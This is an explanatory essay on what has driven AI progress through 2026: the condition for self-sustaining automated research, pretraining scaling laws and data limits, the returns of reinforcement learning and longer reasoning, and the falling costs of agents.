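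METR attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 to AI, yet Claude was leading almost none of the research in February 2026. If METR is right, most of the early gain must have come from AI that worked under close direction. That is possible. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking, in a risk report, that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. But much of the gain could equally have come from another source, such as the large-scale RL that nostalgebraist suspects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it had removed information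 that could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Naam interpreted OpenAI's record on real research tasks that month as showing no improvement. OpenAI later reported that the success rate had doubled, which counts against his interpretation, although the company was evaluating its own product.

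Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models have since appeared. But the results suggest that an agent can carry out every experiment in a project and still not produce a finding that experts accept, which a measure based on completed tasks would miss.

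### The condition for self-sustaining progress

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Whether this loop can keep progress accelerating without more people or chips depends on how much of each gain survives a trip around it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition as a product of three quantities:

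r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which combines researchers, AI agents and computing power for experiments. The term e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the number of ECI points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

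The economists set r at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, and estimate c at 6.5. The condition then holds if e exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research more than about 15 percent more productive.

The estimate starts from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the Claude model of that month, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product about 0.56. A 10 percent improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further 5.5 percent, then 3 percent, and the total gain would level off at about 24 percent. AI would amplify progress,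 but that progress would still need growing inputs from outside.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR has struggled to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, e would be about 0.17 and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. If the true gain was twofold and equally recent, e would be back at about 0.09. The calculation suggests a self-sustaining loop was unlikely over the whole period, but it can't rule one out for the latest models.

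Crossing the threshold might still not produce AGI. AI could become very good at improving algorithms whose results a program can measure, while making little progress on abilities that are hard to score. Some of those improvements are also limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. But a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from few examples and update its weights during use. A language model would then have helped invent a successor with much of what Sutton and Patel say is missing.

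### When experiments run short

Agents can propose and program experiments, but running the experiments takes chips. If a laboratory's researchers think of 100 experiments a week and its computers can run 100, agents that raise the number of ideas to 400 don't increase the number of experiments run. The laboratory gains something by choosing the best ideas, but smarter agents add little beyond that. In the equation, e falls toward zero, and so does the whole product.

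The inputs may be easier to substitute than that. If labor accounts for a third of research spending, then under a standard economic approximation, quadrupling its productivity raises total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6-fold. Over 16 ECI points, that is only 3 percent per point, far below the threshold. It is unknown which case is closer to the truth, because an earlier attempt to estimate how well labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. Experiments are clearly very important to developers, though. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

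Agents also use chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless the total supply grows, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments. Many past algorithmic improvements have also helped large models more than small ones, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might find better algorithms that it couldn't fully use. But researchers may have found that kind of improvement only because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If so, they could look for other kinds.

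More capable AI could bring in more revenue, which developers could use to buy the chips they lack. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model, self-sustaining acceleration becomes easier to reach. Developers would still need outside investors unless customers' payments covered their growing costs, and the economists note that most of the laboratories' budgets currently depend on investors' expectations.

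## What more pretraining has bought

A larger pretraining run produces a model that predicts text slightly better. Researchers can forecast that improvement quite accurately before the run starts, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do or whether anyone will pay for it.

### The two scaling laws

The standard measure of how well a language model predicts text is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a 50 percent chance, its loss on the token is 0.69, and if it gave 10 percent, the loss is 2.3.

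Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI. They found that the network's shape hardly mattered, while the loss fell smoothly with compute C, as long as the developer divided the compute well between a larger model and more training:

L = (constant ÷ C)^0.05

The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 percent (10^−0.05 = 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20).

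This formula allows the loss to fall to zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible because nobody can predict every next word. They calculated that their trends would start to contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-4 took over 20 times as many. The contradiction came from their mistaken advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models and very little on more text.

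Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected it at DeepMind with over 400 training runs. They fitted the loss to the number of parameters N (the network's adjustable numbers) and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer can calculate the best balance between model size and training text for any amount of compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of both, keeping the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per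 parameter.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test and was cheaper to run.

The ratio has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it under three ways of counting parameters. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also got a ratio consistent with 20, but its estimate of the irreducible loss was 1.89 instead of 1.69 when it kept all the experiments in the data. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is still no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore treats such formulas as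 local empirical models, which may not hold at a thousand times the compute.

### Why both sides cite the same curve

With the original Chinchilla constants, the formula gives these losses:

| Model | Loss | Loss above the irreducible 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.81 | 0.11 |

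Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by only 3.5 percent, but it removes about 30 percent of the part that a better model could avoid. Using 100 times the compute halves that avoidable part, though no amount of compute can halve the total. Skeptics can therefore cite the total loss and optimists the avoidable part while agreeing about the curve. With the replication's constants, the avoidable part at Chinchilla's scale is only about half as large as the original constants imply, but it shrinks at a similar rate.

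Neither figure measures what a model can do. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 2 percent lower than Gopher's. But on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 100 is the answer to a calculation, and training raises the model's probability for it from 1 to 50 percent. The average loss falls by ln 50 ÷ 100, or about 0.04, which is about 2 percent of Chinchilla's total loss. Yet a model that almost always failed at these calculations now succeeds half the time. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth fall in loss to economic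 growth, because growth figures don't show which technologies produced the growth.

The loss could also fall by 0.04 because the model had learned thousands of obscure names, and the loss curve is compatible with both explanations. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that returns continue because the world contains so many rare things. Once a model has learned what appears once in a hundred billion tokens, it can start on what appears once in a trillion. If learning rare things accounts for most of the improvement, that supports Marcus's complaint that scaling mainly makes more of the world familiar to models.

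Measures closer to real work show diminishing returns too. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gave an older projection in which raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. A budget of $1 billion would raise the share to 80 percent, and $1 trillion to only 90. Users had already beaten those rates by finding better ways to use existing models. CSET also accepts that a small improvement might still justify the higher cost if it made a model useful for something valuable.

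### How much text is left

If the best ratio is k tokens per parameter, then a run of C operations needs

D = √(k × C ÷ 6)

tokens, so 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. Nesov argues that k itself has risen. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only some of their parameters work on each token. From a 2025 study of sparse models and Meta's finding that 40 tokens per parameter suited Llama 3, he estimates that a model using an eighth of its parameters at a time needs about 120 tokens per active parameter. One using about a thirtieth needs 240. Sparsity is worth having because it improves a model as much as three or six times the compute would, but it raises the number of tokens per active parameter by the same factor.

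The rows below are the training runs that Nesov's 2025 analysis considered possible with the largest systems of 2026 and 2028.

| Training compute | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | At 120 | At 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 115 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens from before 2023, much of it low-quality text that developers would filter out. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, respectively.

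Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with over 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula in which U is the amount of unique text and r is the number of repeats after the first pass:

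equivalent fresh tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−r ÷ 15))

By this formula, four passes through 40 trillion tokens are worth about 150 trillion fresh ones, and 16 passes about 420 trillion. No number of passes is worth more than 640 trillion. Repetition could therefore supply enough data for the 2026 run in the table, but not for the sparse versions of the 2028 run.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives a less optimistic estimate. A second pass is worth almost as much as fresh text, but the average value of repeated tokens falls to half after four or five passes when a model trains on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. Muennighoff's formula puts that point at about 25 passes. In roughly a quarter of the comparisons, repetition left a model worse than a single pass through the same text, which Muennighoff's formula doesn't allow. Larger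 models also tolerated fewer passes through a fixed amount of text, about four at 2 billion parameters compared with 15 at 127 million. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so either formula may fail at current scale.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov applied similar reasoning year by year. He assumes that a developer has up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and that models become sparser in 2028. On these assumptions, the largest models of 2026 have enough data, but those of 2027 need 1.75 times as much as is available, those of 2028 need 4.5 times as much, and those of 2031 need 15 times as much. He expects developers to cover half of each shortage (on a logarithmic scale) by repeating data and half by making the model larger than would otherwise be best. Even the 2031 model would go through its data 3.9 times, which is within the range where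 repetition did fairly little harm in both experiments. The shortage would therefore make pretraining less efficient but not stop it this decade. However, the 200 trillion is a guess, and the leading developers don't disclose how much data they have.

### Synthetic data and other remedies

Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to the training text helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tasks in ordinary English. Choosing better text can also help more than having more of it. Nesov points to one of their tests, in which training twice on the most Wikipedia-like half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it.

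Chai and Xiong found that the order of repetition also matters. Models did much worse when trained on each portion of the data several times in a row than when the repeats were spread out. Splitting repeated text into different tokens on each pass helped only when there was a lot of repetition. Chai and Xiong also cite several studies from 2026 in which other changes to training, such as combining several models or altering the text, improved the results from a fixed dataset.

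Synthetic data is text that models write for other models to learn from. Its supply is almost unlimited, so its quality matters more than its quantity. Nesov guesses that the synthetic text needed to train a model on a trillion-dollar system could be worse than a sixtieth pass through the best human text. No published figures appear to show how much synthetic text the leading 2026 models used in pretraining or how much it helped.

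### Whether pretraining stalled

The claim that pretraining had hit a wall spread after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI had needed several computing clusters to train the model, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and ten times for output. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

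GPT-4.5 may nonetheless have been about as good as its pretraining predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted the relation between compute and benchmark scores across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored on or above the extrapolated line. This is decent evidence that the gains from pretraining had not suddenly stopped. But GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and should also have gained from better methods, so if it was only on the line, the extra compute by itself may have raised scores less than the trend predicts.

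OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, was smaller than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run very likely used less compute too, the first such reversal in the series. The main reason was that OpenAI had found that the money was better spent on later training, chiefly reinforcement learning. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With new techniques for the later training, OpenAI could get an equally good model from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. It could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

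Epoch also notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours, so larger pretraining runs can't explain most of that progress. This doesn't show that larger runs had stopped working, because developers had mostly chosen not to pay for them. Epoch expected this saving to be temporary, since the cost of later training was growing so fast that it would soon rival the cost of pretraining. It expected that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

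That prediction remains unconfirmed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figure for compute, parameters or data. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Neither the developers nor Epoch appear to have published compute estimates for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Mythos 5 or the other leading closed models of 2026. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each large developer uses, but a company's total can't show how much went into one model.

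What exists is guesswork from hardware. Nesov assumes that a developer could devote 200,000 H100 chips to pretraining for three months at 40 percent of full speed:

200,000 × 2 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

He thinks Mythos 5 probably used about this much, which is two to four times his estimates for GPT-4.5. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, based on how much memory Google's chips have. Both calculations estimate what Anthropic could have built. Prices are also an unreliable guide. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and GPT-4.5 cost $75, but the difference could come from a smaller model, cheaper computing or a lower profit margin.

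Nesov also expects the largest model of 2028 to have about 20 times the effective pretraining compute of the largest in 2026, and guesses that it will be better by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1. That would be a large gain, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of pretraining, because Mythos 5 also had more advanced reinforcement learning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released these models as they were before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

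## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have bought

Outsiders can roughly isolate the effects of training for one older pair of models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He assumes that Anthropic made the newer model by training the older one further.

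RL can help a model answer better with the same amount of reasoning, or teach it to make good use of much longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer. To separate these two effects, Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote. He then estimated what it would have scored if it had written only as many tokens as the older model did.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
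|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, Sonnet 3.7 could use reasoning up to 30 times as long, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the improvement to training, based on Sonnet 3.7's performance with reasoning switched off. But even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their estimate of the benefit of training included some of the benefit of longer answers.

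Ord's percentages show who pays for the gains better than they show what caused them. Reinforcement learning is what allowed Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, which the older model couldn't have done. Without that training, Anthropic would have missed out on most of the 28-point gain as well as the 6-point gain.

### How much RL a gain takes

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, Ord asked what gains further RL would bring. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One plots the score against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the other against the compute the model used to answer. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each covers roughly a hundredfold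 increase.

inference: from 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase

RL: from 33% to 66%, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase

Each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so RL needs about twice as many of them for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the inference compute or about 10,000 times the RL compute. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, the score similarly rises from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases in RL compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded, and estimates range from about 4,000 to 11,000 depending on the chart and on whether one fits a straight line or an S-curve.

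By this rule, ten times as much RL helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. OpenAI's later models fit this, since OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3. The rule also fits o3 and GPT-5 if OpenAI increased RL tenfold again, which Ord has to assume. GPT-5 also had improvements that didn't come from RL. Comparing released models can therefore make RL look more effective than it was, as Ord warns in his essay on Sonnet.

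Ord's comparison with pretraining is more speculative. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and two earlier estimates put the equivalent increase in inference at about 1,000-fold. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for one such step. Ord calls this an educated guess, but there is a reason to expect RL to be inefficient. A model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does.

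### Why RL was cheap at first

Despite these poor returns, RL was an excellent use of compute because developers started with so little. In the table, pretraining compute equals 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | — |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

From the first row to the second, the cost of RL rises tenfold, but the total rises only 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive. After that, the total cost grows almost as fast as the cost of RL.

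*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, which left them room for about one more tenfold increase in RL compute before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". To get another improvement as large as one between GPT generations from RL alone, xAI would have to replace each chip in the data center that trained Grok 4 with five data centers of the same size. Running them would take five years of the world's electricity production.

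An expensive increase in RL can still be worth it if it saves enough on inference. Suppose pretraining and RL have each cost one unit so far. Multiplying RL by ten adds nine units, and by Ord's rule the new model needs only a third as many tokens to do the same work. The increase pays for itself if the developer would otherwise have spent more than 13.5 units on inference, nearly seven times what it has spent on training. For the next tenfold increase, the threshold is 135 units. Ord says the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, but they haven't disclosed whether they spend seven times as much. These savings alone might therefore justify one tenfold increase beyond parity with pretraining for a very popular model, but hardly any model could justify two.

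### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a problem by thinking longer, more thinking is usually a cheaper way to improve than more RL. It also accepts that RL helps largely by making long outputs useful. But it recommends taking Ord's figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt", because he inferred it from a few points on charts without numbers.

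Better RL methods could also change the slope, and even a small change matters a lot because the slope determines an exponent. If researchers doubled the slope, the same gain would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which one training method had more than twice the slope of another, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, since it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch thinks better and more varied practice tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

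### Predictable curves with ceilings

The experiments Epoch cites give a more complicated picture than either side's summary. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on RL, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on some 53,000 mathematics problems, kept back 1,000 for testing, and found that the share it solved followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

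R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In some of their runs B was about 2. With that value, the model has made 90 percent of its total gain at three times M and 99 percent at ten times M. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore add about half of the total gain or almost none of it, depending on how much compute the developer has already used.

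When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, the curve closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Different training methods had different ceilings, and some that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

These results support Epoch's claim that the slope is not fixed. In one respect they suggest a worse outlook than Ord's straight line, because a developer who keeps training the same model on the same problems eventually gains nothing. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, or by using a larger model, which overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. But the larger model takes more compute to pretrain, and longer answers take more compute at every use. RL therefore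 seems to work best alongside the other kinds of scaling. Ord has come to a similar view and suggests that developers might divide compute between pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2.

It is hard to tell from a short run whether the gains follow a straight line or an S-curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions held up well on mathematics and poorly on coding and planning. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but only in scores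 on the training tasks. The study's near-doubling of compute is also a very short extrapolation compared with the four to six tenfold increases in Ord's argument.

### Whether RL creates abilities

If RL only draws out what pretraining has already put into a model, then a better RL method can't make up for a weak base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this at Tsinghua University by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is its chance of success on a single attempt, then

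pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and RL changes these rates to 80 percent and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 6 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

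Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems involving images. The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one model's RL training, its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while its score at 256 attempts fell.

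Lucky guesses explain little of this. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two competition problems. None of the six RL algorithms they tried widened the range of problems solved, but distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did.

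Later studies dispute how general the result is. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* found that three of four RL-trained models stayed well ahead of their base versions, but it tested only up to 16 attempts, and base models often need more than that to catch up. ProRL, which trained a small model for much longer than usual, reported solutions that its base model could not produce. Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better than their base versions on one attempt but worse on 1,024. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model almost never solved, RL on mathematics raised the single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the score at 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems in training reversed the direction of RL's effect on scores for a set of programming contests.

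Cheng and colleagues also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a much faster binary search in 11 of 16 attempts.

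That doesn't prove that the strategy came from RL. If the base model used binary search in 1 percent of its attempts, there would still be an 85 percent chance of not seeing it in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies more common. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* suggests that RL can combine skills into new kinds of reasoning if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about how RL affects a model's ability to combine skills than about how other training methods affect it.

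For long tasks, it matters little whether RL creates an ability or draws out one the model already has. If a job has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, its chance of finishing is 0.5^100, or about one in 10^30, so no feasible number of attempts would succeed. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 99 percent, the model finishes 37 percent of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time. Epoch says RL has made possible tasks that no amount of inference could achieve before, including many of METR's. The pass@k experiments used problems that a model answers in one go, so they provide little evidence about agents. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer interaction with an environment might let RL go beyond the base model, and left open whether much more RL would do so.

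The experiments support the view that RL makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of solutions it tries. A model that has practiced heavily on checkable problems may become worse at finding an unusual approach, which is a drawback if the goal is research. This narrowing also gives some support to the skeptics' complaint that high benchmark scores come from practice on similar tasks.

### What a frontier result costs

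METR's time horizon does not account for what an agent costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated an hourly rate for agents by dividing the cost of an agent's attempt by the time a skilled person would need for the task. He used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation, on which a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

| Agent | Task | Cost per human hour of work |
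|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Length at which it is cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near the longest it can do | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Length at which it is cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

Each agent is cheap on tasks well within its ability and expensive near its limit. A GPT-5 attempt costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and about $240 on a 2-hour one. At its limit the agent also fails half the time, so an employer who retries until it succeeds pays, on average, about twice the price of one attempt and still has to check the work.

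Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further behind the published horizons. He considers the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, possibly at several times their true level.

Epoch's main objection is that METR tested all of these models when they were at the frontier, and the cost of matching a frontier model's performance soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on Epoch's FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach that score. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell about threefold.

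A threefold fall in cost over eight months is about fivefold in a year, and Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a piece of work that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. Costs fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones (distillation), models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve. Epoch warns that the trend might slow, since very small models may never make good agents. It also warns that the measured fall may partly be an overstatement, because distilled models do better on benchmarks than on other work.

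Ord and Epoch can both be right about prices, and the result depends on how the two trends combine. Suppose an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first becomes able to do a task. If costs fall five to tenfold a year, it will match the person's price after 12 to 17 months. As long as new abilities always start at about ten times the human price, affordable AI stays that far behind the frontier but improves just as fast. The gap grows, as Ord describes, only if the starting price keeps rising relative to human wages. If it tripled every year, for example, affordable abilities would advance at about 60 to 70 percent of the frontier's pace. METR's chart suggests that the starting price was rising in 2025, but it has too little data to show how fast.

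High prices would also matter less if longer tasks were worth disproportionately more. A reader suggested this to Ord in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), citing OpenAI's claim that its compute and revenue had both tripled each year. Ord believed the figures but doubted that the compute had caused the revenue growth. He thought it more likely that OpenAI's revenue determined how much compute it could afford.

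### Whether 2026 brought a slowdown

In the same thread, Ord said he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and a clearer one from 2027. He thought developers could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a training run ten times larger than GPT-4's. He didn't rule out a new kind of scaling taking over, as RL had when pretraining slowed. But since nobody can count on that, he expected extra compute to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had before.

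Ord had expected total progress to slow at least slightly, but neither METR's time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a slowdown in 2026. He also thinks ideas and researchers will matter more as compute matters less, which fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration.

He had given two reasons why a slowdown might not show up in benchmarks. METR doesn't limit what an agent may spend, so the time horizons it measures can keep rising while costs rise sharply. And companies apply RL mainly to tasks that they care about and can check, so progress elsewhere may be slower than the scores suggest. Both points are reasonable, but they make it hard for any benchmark result from 2026 to count as evidence against him.

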